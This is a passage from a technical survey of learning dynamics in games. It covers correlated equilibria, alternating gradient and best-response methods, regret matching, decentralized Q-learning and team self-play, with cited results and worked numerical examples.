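A common way around these difficulties is to look for a correlated equilibrium instead. A referee draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying any recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to ignore the referee before hearing the recommendation, which leaves fewer ways to deviate. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

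In Shapley's game, the referee could pick one of the six pairs in the best-response cycle with equal probability. If the referee tells player 1 to choose action 2, player 2's action is equally likely to be 2 or 3. Actions 2 and 3 are then each worth ½ to player 1 and action 1 is worth nothing, so player 1 has no reason to disobey. The same reasoning applies to player 2. Each player earns ½, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium. Alternating best response visits these six pairs equally often, so the distribution of pairs it plays is a correlated equilibrium even though its policies never converge. This result depends on the game's symmetry and does not hold for best-response cycles in general.

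In one-shot games, linear programming finds correlated equilibria efficiently. Without a referee, players who all use no-regret rules can also learn to play so that the distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Under a no-regret rule, a player's average payoff eventually falls at most negligibly short of what the best fixed action in hindsight would have earned.

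*Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) proves that in Markov games with a fixed number of steps, after T rounds of learning, no player can gain more than an amount proportional to (log T)/T by ignoring the recommendations. The previous bound was proportional to (log T)⁵/T. Leaving out constants, the new bound is about 0.00001 after a million rounds, compared with 0.5 for the previous one. The new bound also grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of actions. The best bound for full correlated equilibria has the same dependence on T but grows with the number of actions to the power 2.5. With 100 actions, that factor is about 100,000, compared with about 21 for the coarse equilibrium bound.

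Yorulmaz and Basar assume that players can look up the expected reward and transition probabilities of each action against the others' current policies. Learning from sampled play alone would be harder. At each step, the players draw one of the earlier rounds at random and use the policies from that round. They all have to draw the same round, so the result is not a pair of separate policies.

One drawback of accepting a weaker target is that the players need a shared signal. In the coordination game, two players earn 1 only if they both choose A or both choose B. If a referee tosses a coin and recommends A or B to both, they can earn 1 every time, instead of the ½ they average by randomising separately. Two populations without a common signal, such as a public lottery, cannot carry out this correlated plan.

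A coarse correlated equilibrium can also include actions that no sensible player would take. Suppose player 1 has a third action that works like A but yields 0.1 less. Half the time, the referee recommends this action to player 1 and A to player 2; otherwise, it recommends B to both. Player 1 earns 0.95 on average by following the recommendations. If it decides in advance to ignore them, it matches player 2 half the time and earns at most 0.5, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A full correlated equilibrium rules this out, because player 1 would do better by playing A whenever the referee recommended the third action.

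Finding stationary policies remains hard even when players can correlate their actions. The hardness theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues already covers coarse correlated equilibria in which the referee's distribution depends only on the current state. However, only one player acts in each state of their games, so correlation makes no difference. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that the problem remains PPAD-complete when two players move simultaneously, each has two actions, and only one of them controls the transitions. Correlation can matter in these games, so the difficulty is not simply that of finding Nash equilibria.

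The difficulty disappears if the policies can depend on more than the current state. If they can also depend on the step number, backward induction finds approximate coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time. Farina and colleagues note that in games with one controller, no-regret learning is also efficient if the players draw one pair of stationary policies at the start and follow it throughout. Their behaviour then depends on the initial draw as well as the current state, which links their choices across states and over time.

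Stationary policies also exclude strategies that need memory, such as tit-for-tat. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) describes such strategies as often necessary for the best outcomes in general-sum games. Even among stationary correlated equilibria, finding the best one is NP-hard.

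## Taking small alternating steps instead of full best responses

On its turn, a population can change its policy slightly in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, instead of switching to a full best response. Researchers call this a policy gradient method.

For a stationary policy, the slope of the payoff with respect to π₁(a|s) is proportional to how often play visits s times the value of taking a there if both populations keep their current policies afterwards. The population multiplies each slope by the step size η, adds the result to the corresponding probability, and then moves to the nearest policy whose probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. With a known model, the slopes can be found by solving linear equations, whereas a full best response takes a linear program.

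Near a mixed equilibrium, a full best response changes a player's strategy too much. In the token game, a tiny shift in player 2's probability made player 1 send every time. With a gradient step, a small advantage leads to only a small change in strategy, but the procedure needs many more turns and may still circle the equilibrium.

### The game xy

Suppose one player chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses a number y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, the game is matching pennies, where choosing heads with probability p corresponds to choosing the number 2p − 1.

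If the players step at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. Their squared distance from equilibrium is then

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so every round multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, a distance of 1 grows to 1.6 after 100 rounds and to 145 after 1,000. Smaller steps slow this growth but do not stop it.

If the players alternate, x moves first, to x′ = x − ηy, and y responds to the new value, moving to y′ = y + ηx′. Substituting x = x′ + ηy and then y = y′ − ηx′ gives

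x² + y² − ηxy = x′² + y² + ηx′y = x′² + y′² − ηx′y′.

The quantity x² + y² − ηxy therefore never changes. When η is below 2, this keeps the players on an ellipse around the equilibrium, and they go round it forever. At η = 0.1, starting from (1, 0), a circuit takes about 63 rounds, and the players' distance from the equilibrium stays within 3% of 1.

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved the same in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* for zero-sum games with payoff xᵀAy, where x and y are vectors whose entries can be any real numbers. If the steps are small enough, the players' strategies stay bounded but don't converge, and from almost every starting point they repeatedly return arbitrarily close to it.

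### What averaging adds

The average of the alternating steps does converge. Each move changes x by −η times the current y, so the sum of y over T rounds is (x₀ − x_T)/η. Since x stays on the ellipse, this sum cannot exceed about 20 when η = 0.1 and play starts from (1, 0). After 1,000 rounds, the average of y is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium, and a similar argument applies to x. The formula also holds for simultaneous steps, but there x_T grows exponentially, so the average diverges too.

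A step can push probabilities outside their valid range, so in a one-shot game each step ends by moving to the nearest valid policy. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) gives a method of this kind whose averages have a Nash gap proportional to 1/T after T rounds, compared with the classical guarantee of 1/√T for simultaneous steps. The step size must stay below a threshold, which the method finds by trial. If the step is small enough, the sum of certain error terms stays within a known limit, so the method tracks this sum and halves the step whenever the sum exceeds the limit.

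### Alternating regret

A player's regret is the difference between its total loss and the loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ordinary regret scores each policy once, against the opponent's policy in the same round. When players take turns, however, each policy meets two opposing policies: the one it responded to and the one that responds to it. Alternating regret counts both. If f_t(x) is the loss of policy x against the opponent's tth policy, with f₀ = 0, then after T rounds it is

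Σ_t [f_{t−1}(x_t) + f_t(x_t)] − min_x Σ_t [f_{t−1}(x) + f_t(x)].

In a zero-sum game, the two players' alternating regrets sum to 2T times the Nash gap of their average policies, up to an additive constant. The average policies therefore converge quickly when the regrets grow slowly.

Alternating regret is easier to keep low than ordinary regret because the player already knows f_{t−1} when it chooses x_t. Against an adversary, ordinary regret must grow like √T in the worst case. But Bailey and colleagues showed that, for gradient steps with unconstrained policies, alternating regret against a fixed policy x is at most the squared distance from x to the starting policy, divided by η, whatever the opponent does.

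*Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) gives the best possible bound for players who randomise over d actions. With losses between −1 and 1, its method keeps alternating regret below 8 ln d for every T, whereas earlier bounds grew like T^(1/3). No method can avoid the growth with ln d. The method is a variant of Hedge, a standard rule that gives an action exponentially less weight as its past losses grow. The variant also shifts probability towards actions that do well against the opponent's latest policy, because that policy will count again in the alternating regret.

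If both players use this rule in a zero-sum one-shot game, the Nash gap of their average strategies is at most proportional to (ln d)/T. With two actions each, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.02 in fewer than 400 rounds, whereas fictitious play needs roughly 10,000 rounds in matching pennies.

The result also covers two-player general-sum one-shot games. Drawing at random from the policy pairs recorded after each turn gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, again with an error proportional to (ln d)/T. For earlier uncoupled methods, the error had an extra factor that grew with log T. Neither guarantee applies to the current policies, which may keep changing.

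### Alternating regret matching

Regret matching needs no step size. For each action, a player keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by choosing that action, and plays the actions with positive totals with probabilities proportional to those totals. Poker programs rely on this family of rules. Cepheus, which nearly solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015, and Libratus, which beat top professionals at the no-limit version, both updated the players in turn.

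Theory has mostly covered simultaneous updates. One of the strongest versions in practice counts the latest gain twice, in effect predicting that the opponent's next policy will resemble its last. Nobody has proved that this version converges in general when players alternate. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, count the latest gain one and a half times instead, and prove three results for every finite zero-sum one-shot game:

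| What they measure under alternating updates | Guarantee after T rounds |
|---|---|
| Nash gap of the average policies | proportional to 1/T |
| Smallest Nash gap of any pair so far | proportional to 1/√T |
| Current policies | converge to a single equilibrium, with no stated rate |

The order of moves matters for the last of these. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that is always worse than the others. Both players start by choosing all four actions with equal probability. The fourth action only pushes their first update away from equilibrium, to probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the original three. The Nash gap then never settles below 1/√3 (about 0.58) if the players update simultaneously, but the same rule converges to the equilibrium from the same start if they alternate.

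They also applied the rule separately at each decision point in 15 sequential games, including poker, liar's dice and Battleship, and compared it with the related fully predictive rule. Their rule needed fewer iterations to reach a target accuracy in 20 of 33 comparisons and more in 6, with 7 ties. The theorem's convergence guarantee does not cover these games, so the results are evidence only of practical speed.

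### A fast learner against a slow one

Averaging is less useful in Markov games because the average of two good policies can be worse than either. Proofs for these games are therefore about the individual policies. One way to control these policies is to give the players very different step sizes.

The game xy, with x and y both restricted to between −1 and 1, shows the effect. Suppose y's steps are 10,000 times as large as x's, and both are small. While x is clearly positive, y climbs to its best response, 1, and x drifts down towards 0. Once x passes 0, y moves to −1 before x has gone far. x overshoots 0 by about the square root of the ratio of its step size to y's, so it stays within about 0.01 of equilibrium and can lose at most about 0.01 to any opponent. Meanwhile y keeps swinging between −1 and 1, so the method finds a good policy only for the slow player.

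Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works in zero-sum Markov games. Their proof depends on a property called gradient dominance. Against a fixed opponent, if a player explores enough and no small change to its policy would help much, then no large change would either, so the player cannot get stuck far from a best response.

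The slow player's policy barely changes from one episode to the next, so the fast player faces almost the same decision process for many steps. Its gradient steps move it toward a best response faster than the slow player's updates shift that best response. The slow player then improves the payoff it can guarantee against a responding opponent, as in the Hoffman–Karp scheme. Both players update after every episode, and the difference in speed replaces taking turns.

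The theorem shows that the slow player's policy gets within ε of the best guarantee when the slow player's step size is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fast player's step size is about 30,000 times as large. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. The bound holds on average over the slow player's policies during the run, so a randomly chosen one is good in expectation, but the last one may not be. Finding a good policy for the fast player takes a second run with the roles reversed.

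Each player needs to see only the state and its own actions and rewards, but the players must agree beforehand on which of them will learn more slowly. The game must also have some chance of ending at every step, and the bound worsens if best responses lead to states where episodes rarely start.

### Making the current policies converge

A small penalty for extreme policies can turn the circles into inward spirals. In the game xy, suppose the penalties are τx²/2 for x and τy²/2 for y. Alternating steps then multiply the size of the orbit by 1 − ητ each round, if η and τ are small. With η = τ = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium halves about every 69 rounds. The equilibrium stays at 0 in this example, but in most games a penalty moves it, so a method must keep the penalty small or reduce it over time.

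Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, give each player a bonus for randomness, which has a similar effect. With suitable choices of this bonus, alternating gradient steps bring the current policies to an equilibrium of the original game.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2025) extends alternating steps to a wider class of games. In a convex Markov game, payoffs can depend on the frequencies of states and actions, not just on a sum of rewards. For example, a player might get a higher payoff for visiting many different states or for imitating a demonstrator. Such payoffs cannot be split into a value for each state, so value iteration and the linear program for a best response no longer apply. Gradients still exist, however.

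Their method penalises one player for concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty makes that player's best response unique and makes it change gradually as the opponent's policy changes. Without a penalty, as in the game with payoff xy, the best response can jump from −1 to 1 when x passes 0. If the two players use different step sizes and the starting distribution includes every state, alternating steps reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64. The guarantee applies to the best pair of policies in the run, which must still be identified.

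If each player's payoff is strongly curved in the frequencies, the number of iterations grows only like log(1/ε), and the last pair converges in expectation. Ordinary Markov games do not meet this condition because their payoffs are linear in the frequencies.

Kalogiannis and colleagues tested the method on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action, where players remember the previous round. Over 100 random starts, the amount an opponent could exploit fell to a small positive level. With a stronger penalty, the method converged faster but to a worse final result. Both players used a step size of 0.1, so the experiment did not test the separation of speeds that the theorem requires.

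*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the strongest recent guarantee for current policies in ordinary zero-sum Markov games. The players update along one continuous run of play and see only states, their own actions and their own payoffs. With high probability, the Nash gap is at most proportional to t^(−1/4) at every step t of the run, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many steps, compared with 256 times for the smoothed responses of Chen and colleagues and more than 512 times for the previous method with a guarantee at every step.

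In Zhang's method, the players update simultaneously, but their policies again change faster than their estimates of future value. The method holds the estimates fixed until play has visited every state, which gives each policy time to adjust, and then changes the estimates by a limited amount.

The theorem assumes that play reaches every state from every other within an expected L steps, whatever stationary policies the players use. The bound is far too large to predict running times. With two actions per player, L = 10 and γ = 0.9, the bound for reducing the gap to 0.1 is about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, even without constants and logarithms.

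### Potential games

The order of moves matters much less when players take small steps in a Markov potential game. In such a game, one function, called the potential, rises by exactly what a player gains from changing policy alone. Each player's gradient with respect to their own policy is therefore also the potential's, so simultaneous gradient steps are gradient ascent on the potential. If the steps are small enough, their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects, which avoids the mismatches that simultaneous best responses cause in the coordination game.

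*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves that players who update in parallel with exact gradients reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². The update rule does not weight updates by how often play visits each state, since that would slow learning in rarely visited states, and the bound does not depend explicitly on the number of states. When players must estimate gradients from play and represent values with a linear function, the number of samples needed is at most proportional to 1/ε⁵. Both bounds apply to an average over the run, so some pair of policies during the run is close to equilibrium, but not necessarily the last pair.

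A single gradient rule has been shown to converge in both zero-sum and common-payoff Markov games, and the players do not need to know which kind they are playing.

### General-sum games that repel gradient steps

Small steps can fail in general-sum linear-quadratic games, a standard test case from control theory. The state is a list of numbers, and the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions. Each player's loss is a quadratic function of the state and its own action. A policy is a matrix that maps the state to an action. Against a fixed opponent, gradient steps lead a player to its best response.

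*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) proves that when both players learn, the slopes are all zero only at Nash equilibria. The players therefore cannot stop anywhere else, but they may never stop. At some equilibria, errors shrink in certain directions and grow in others. Players who start at random near such an equilibrium almost surely do not converge to it, however small their steps.

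To see how common this is, Mazumdar and colleagues generated games in which the state is two numbers and each player's action is one number, so each policy has two parameters. For each setting of the second player's costs and influence on the state, they drew 1,000 random versions of how the state evolves. The share of games with an equilibrium that repels gradient steps ranged from 0% to 25%, depending on the setting. In two of the games with such an equilibrium, they started the players' policies within 0.25 of it and used a step size of 0.05. The policies moved away and settled into a cycle, and their averages did not converge to the equilibrium either.

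The players in these experiments moved simultaneously, but with small steps, taking turns would not prevent the failure. The order of moves changes each round's result only by an amount proportional to η², while the errors in these games grow in proportion to η. Order decided the outcome in the game xy because the effects proportional to η in that game don't change the distance to the equilibrium. The equilibria are not hard to find, since Mazumdar and colleagues computed them with an iterative method that uses both players' costs.

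Zero-sum linear-quadratic games have no equilibria of this repelling kind. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) gives leader-follower methods that converge globally to equilibrium. Convergence is slower than exponential when the leader takes natural gradient steps, which rescale the ordinary gradient. With a quasi-Newton method, which also accounts for curvature, the number of correct digits eventually roughly doubles with each step.

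Hambly, Xu and Yang proved in 2021 that natural gradient steps converge to equilibrium in general-sum games that last a fixed number of periods, if the state receives enough random noise. The amount of noise required depends on the game's other parameters.

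## When each response is learned by reinforcement learning

In most practical uses of alternating best response, there is no table of rewards and transition probabilities from which to compute a response, so a population learns one from the rewards it receives over many episodes against the other's fixed policy. Limited training produces only an approximate best response, which earns less than the best possible payoff by some amount ε.

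Q-learning, a standard method, shows where the error comes from. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of each action in each state. When it takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, it updates

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

where α is the learning rate. Against a fixed stationary policy, the estimates converge to the true values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α at a suitable rate. With a finite budget they are still noisy when training ends, especially in states that play rarely reaches.

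Deciding whether a new policy is better than the old one also takes samples. If the total reward of an episode has a standard deviation of 5, an average over 10,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.05, and halving that takes four times as many episodes. Picking the trained policy with the highest average tends to overestimate its reward. With ten equally good policies, the overestimate is about 0.08, so a population should measure its chosen policy again on fresh episodes before switching.

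### The same error in two games

In a potential game, small learning errors leave only a small Nash gap. Suppose every learned response is within ε of the best, and a population adopts it only if it earns more than the current policy. Each switch then raises the potential, so the run still stops. When both populations keep their policies, neither can gain more than ε by switching, so the Nash gap is at most 2ε. Errors from earlier turns do not add up, because each response is measured against the opponent's current policy. The switching threshold in Nash coordinate ascent gives a similar guarantee when the comparisons are noisy.

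In other games, an error of the same size can have a much larger effect. Suppose both players in matching pennies can also stay out. If both stay out, both earn zero. A player who chooses heads or tails while the other stays out loses 0.05 to the other. Both staying out is an equilibrium, and exact best responses that start there remain there.

Now suppose player 1 overestimates heads by slightly more than 0.05 and switches to it. Player 2's best response is tails, which wins 1, and the two then cycle as in ordinary matching pennies, even if every later response is exact. One error of about 0.05 has raised the Nash gap from 0 to 2. Another error of that size cannot end the cycle, because against a player who has chosen a side, staying out earns only 0.05 while the winning side earns 1. A rule that ignores estimated gains below 0.2 would have prevented the switch to heads, but it would not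 end the cycle once it had begun.

### States the fixed opponent never reaches

An exact best response is optimal from every state, but a learned one is trained only in the states that come up in play. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, illustrate the problem with a small game. Player 1 publicly chooses left, middle or right, and player 2 then earns 1 for choosing a different direction and −1 for choosing the same one. If player 1 always goes left during training, player 2 learns to avoid left. Its response to middle or right is arbitrary, because it never encountered those moves in training.

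Suppose player 2 responds to middle by playing middle. On its next turn, player 1 finds this weakness and switches to middle, and player 2 then learns to avoid middle. If player 2 stores a separate entry for each state, it keeps what it learned about left, and within three rounds it has no mistakes left to correct. If it uses a neural network, training on middle can change how it responds to left, and player 1 can then go back to left. The run may cycle indefinitely, although with exact best responses the procedure would settle after player 2's first turn.

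A cycle in training therefore does not show that the game itself makes best responses cycle. A new policy may lose to an old opponent that its predecessor could beat, either because the loss is unavoidable, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no single action beats both rock and scissors, or because of forgetting, as in Liu and colleagues' game. One can check by training a single policy against the old and new opponents together. If it learns to beat both, the game did not force the earlier loss.

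Forgetting also affects methods that store old policies, such as policy-space response oracles, if one network represents all the policies. As Liu and colleagues point out, training the network on a new policy can alter the old ones in states where earlier training had not determined their behaviour. Later responses are then trained against opponents that have changed when they should have stayed fixed. Training methods that reward randomness do not solve this, because they also determine behaviour only in the states they visit.

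Their remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the network during each round and train the new response against the frozen policies. The shared network then learns to imitate the new response and to reproduce the old policies in every state their players might reach. If the imitation is exact, the process converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, as it would with separate networks. Sharing a network is still worthwhile because each new policy can reuse skills such as movement and perception instead of relearning them.

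### An opponent that keeps changing

If both sides learn at once, each collects data about a policy that the other is about to change. Freezing the opponent avoids this and makes the computation much easier, because learning a best response to a fixed stationary policy is ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning, for which efficient algorithms exist. By contrast, Bai, Jin and Yu proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) that learning a best response to an arbitrary policy with memory is as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that some cryptographic schemes assume to be intractable.

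To see what makes this problem hard, suppose an opponent plays 100 random bits and then a final bit that the learner has to predict. The opponent has secretly picked some of the 100 positions. Its final bit is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, except that it flips this bit 10% of the time. A learner that knows the positions predicts correctly in 90% of episodes. A learner that has the right set except for one position is correct only half the time, so it gets no sign that it is close. A few hundred episodes contain enough information to identify the positions, but no known algorithm finds them in time polynomial in the number of bits.

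The opponent needs no memory if it can change its policy between episodes. It can draw all the bits in advance and then follow a policy that depends only on the state and step number. Each policy is easy to respond to once known, but the learner still faces the same prediction problem. Bai and colleagues prove that both kinds of opponent are hard to learn against even with two states and two actions per player.

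These are worst-case results, and an opponent trying to earn rewards need not behave like this. In zero-sum games, Bai and colleagues show that an equilibrium is easier to learn than a response to an arbitrary opponent. When both players use their algorithm, Nash V-learning, the Nash gap falls to ε after at most on the order of H⁶S(A + B)/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, and A and B the numbers of actions. The resulting policies need memory, and running them requires storing the policies from all of training. The hardness result does rule out getting such a guarantee by giving each player an efficient learner with low regret against every possible opponent, because no such learner exists if parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers think.

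### Freezing both policies for a phase

Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel found a way for both sides to learn over the same period without facing a moving target. In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, they divide play into exploration phases and let policies change only between phases. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and does not even need to know that another player exists. It repeats these steps:

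1. Keep one deterministic policy for a whole phase of T steps, but at each step choose a random action with a small probability ρ.
2. Update the Q estimates throughout the phase.
3. At the end, check whether the policy's action in every state is within a tolerance δ of the best estimate. If so, keep the policy.
4. Otherwise, keep the policy anyway with probability λ. With probability 1 − λ, switch to a random policy among those that pass the check.

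Both players may switch policies after the same phase, so the procedure does not strictly alternate. Simultaneous updates need inertia, which comes from the probability λ of keeping a poor policy.

With a suitable tolerance δ, approximate value estimates still give the exact set of best responses. Let δ̄ be the smallest non-zero difference between the values of two actions in the same state, over all deterministic policies of the opponent. Suppose the error in every estimate is less than both δ/2 and (δ̄ − δ)/2. The estimates of two equally good best actions then differ by less than δ, so both actions pass the check. Any worse action has a value at least δ̄ below the best, so its estimate is more than δ below and it fails. In the game with the option of staying out, δ̄ is 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.025 allows errors below 0.0125.

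Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence for weakly acyclic games, where a sequence of at most L single-player best responses leads from any deterministic pair to an equilibrium. Whenever the estimates are accurate, inertia gives the players some probability p of following the right sequence within L phases. Once they reach an equilibrium, they stay there until an estimate goes wrong. If the probability of a bad estimate during L phases is q, the long-run probability of being at equilibrium is at least

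(1 − q)p / (q + (1 − q)p) − q.

For p = 0.25 and q = 0.01, this is about 95%. For p = 0.001 and the same q, it is 8%, so games with long paths to equilibrium need much more reliable estimates. Longer phases make q smaller, and if the phases lengthen fast enough, the policies settle at an equilibrium with probability 1. But a player cannot work out the required length beforehand, because δ̄ depends on the unknown game.

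Arslan and Yüksel tested the algorithm on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The state records whether both cooperated at the last step, but it is wrong 30% of the time. If the players are patient enough, the game has two deterministic equilibria. In one, players cooperate when the state indicates that both just cooperated, and in the other they always defect. They ran the algorithm for 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible pairs of starting policies, alongside a version with exact responses.

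| Steps per phase | Share of phases at an equilibrium | Share of phases with the same policies as the exact version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

With phases of 1,000 steps, the players were at an equilibrium almost all the time, but their policies matched the exact version's in only 69% of phases, probably because the two versions often settled at different equilibria. Errors in the learned responses can therefore affect which equilibrium a run reaches, even when they hardly affect whether it reaches one. The experiment used a tolerance of 0, which the theorem does not allow, so it supports the general approach but does not directly test the theorem.

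The same paper has a second algorithm for games in which best responses cycle. In each phase, a player evaluates its current policy and one randomly drawn alternative, and it may switch if the alternative is better, even if it is not the best. In the game with the option of staying out, a player who is losing at heads or tails can then move to staying out. The other player's best response is to stay out too, which brings both back to the equilibrium. However, each player must keep a second set of estimates and wait for useful alternatives to be drawn.

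### Overlapping phases and gradual switches

Players need some coordination to agree on when each phase ends. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each player choose its own phase lengths, so one player may change policy in the middle of another's phase. The other player's earlier data are then misleading. If that player weights all its data equally, 1,000 samples from before the change still make up half of an average after 1,000 more. With a constant learning rate of 0.08 instead, the weight of an old estimate falls below 2% after 50 updates.

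Constant rates leave some noise in the estimates, so the theorem requires small rates and long phases. Inertia also helps, because it makes one player likely to keep its policy while the other learns. Under these conditions, the probability that play in a weakly acyclic game is at an equilibrium can be made as close to 1 as desired.

Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a game with two states, two actions per player and a discount factor of 0.8. In the first state, the players want to choose the same action. In the second, matching has a lower immediate cost, but choosing different actions is more likely to return them to the first state, where costs are lower. If both players correct a mistake at the same time, each responds to a policy that the other has just dropped. Phase lengths varied at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps. Across 500 runs from random starts, 26% began at an equilibrium,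 73% were at one after 20,000 steps and 98% were at one after 40,000.

In games that are not weakly acyclic, similar algorithms are only guaranteed to lead play into a minimal set of policies that best responses never leave, and play may cycle within that set. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) extends the approach to find the best joint policy, instead of any equilibrium, for teams with a common reward. Its algorithm stores how well past policies performed and also searches at random.

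All these versions need exploration to be kept low, because the opponent's random actions can change the best response. Suppose an action earns 1 if the opponent chooses A and loses 20 if it chooses B. The action is worth 1 against an opponent who always chooses A, but −0.05 if exploration leads the opponent to choose B 5% of the time.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) makes exploration part of the policy. Each learner estimates the value of the policy it will follow, including the random actions. If the phases are long enough, play in weakly acyclic games converges, at any fixed exploration rate, to an equilibrium among policies that explore at that rate. If the rate is high, this equilibrium may be far from an equilibrium of the original game.

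The learners also change policy gradually. After each phase, a player moves the action values it uses to choose actions only part of the way towards its new estimates, and its policy changes when a different action has the best value. These partial updates can determine which equilibrium the players reach.

Suppose two players each earn 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Player 1 is at A, player 2 is at B, and each rates its current action 1 point above the other. Player 1's new estimates put B 1 point above A, so it switches once its estimates have moved halfway to the new ones. Player 2's new estimates put A 3 points above B, so it switches after a quarter of the way. If both players' estimates move at the same slow rate, player 2 switches first and the players meet at A. With immediate switches and equal inertia, they would be equally likely to meet at A or B.

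Slow updating favours the switch that makes the larger difference to payoffs, but that switch does not always lead to the better equilibrium. Martucci and colleagues studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players remember the last step. Depending on the discount factor and exploration rate, the game has a cooperative equilibrium, one in which both players always defect, or both equilibria. When both equilibria exist, slower updating made cooperation more likely for some payoffs and defection more likely for others.

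### Learners that value payoffs differently

A best response also depends on how a learner values its rewards. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated repeated games, with two actions per player, between agents that maximise expected reward and agents modelled on people. The human-like agents follow cumulative prospect theory, a behavioural economics model in which losses count more than gains and people overweight small probabilities. Some of these agents know the payoffs, and others learn by Q-learning.

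These preferences can move an equilibrium. In the version of matching pennies where player 1 wins 3 if both coins show heads, a player 1 without these preferences is indifferent when player 2 chooses heads with probability 1/3. With the typical parameter values that Waldner and colleagues list, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If player 1 has these values and judges gains and losses relative to 0, it is indifferent when player 2 chooses heads with probability of about 0.36. Player 2's equilibrium policy therefore changes even though its own payoffs and preferences do not.

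With prospect-theory preferences, a player may also value a mixture of two equally good actions less than either action alone, in which case a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Alternating responses could then fail to settle, no matter how accurate each response is. Waldner and colleagues therefore use a weaker equilibrium, in which the probabilities describe what each player believes about the other's action. In some of their simulations, the human-like agents behaved almost the same as the standard ones, but in others they showed anomalies that earlier theory had predicted.

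### Neural policies for teams

When a population is a team whose members learn separately, training can stop well short of a best response even if the opponent's policy is fixed. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. A team plays rock if both members choose 0, scissors if both choose 1, and paper if they differ. If both teams play scissors, a member who changes alone turns the team's move into paper, which loses. To win, both members would have to change together, which turns the team's move into rock.

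In experiments by Xu and colleagues, self-play, in which a policy trains against itself, got stuck at scissors. Policy-space response oracles also got stuck when each new response started from the previous policy, but slowly approached the equilibrium when each response started from scratch. The game was the same in both cases, so the oracle method's initial failure came from poor optimisation. Xu and colleagues also proved that, in a larger game with two teams of N members, many self-play methods miss the team equilibrium from nearly every random start when N is large, and that training against a fixed opponent succeeds from more starts.

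Fictitious Cross-Play trains a main policy without ever resetting it. The main policy plays 20% of its episodes against itself and the rest against stored versions of itself and of a set of counter-policies. Each new counter-policy, by contrast, starts from scratch or from an early checkpoint and learns to beat the main policy's past versions. The main policy and the counter-policy train at the same time instead of taking turns, but most of their opponents are frozen.

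Xu and colleagues compared Fictitious Cross-Play with six other methods in a grid-world battle between teams of three. They trained new opponents against each method's final policies to estimate how much an opponent could gain. Averaged over three runs, the estimate was 10.6 for Fictitious Cross-Play, 21.2 for the next-best method and 28.7 for plain self-play. Self-play produced teams that waited at the edge of the map, because a member who advanced alone would face three opponents, while Fictitious Cross-Play produced teams that waited for a chance to attack together.

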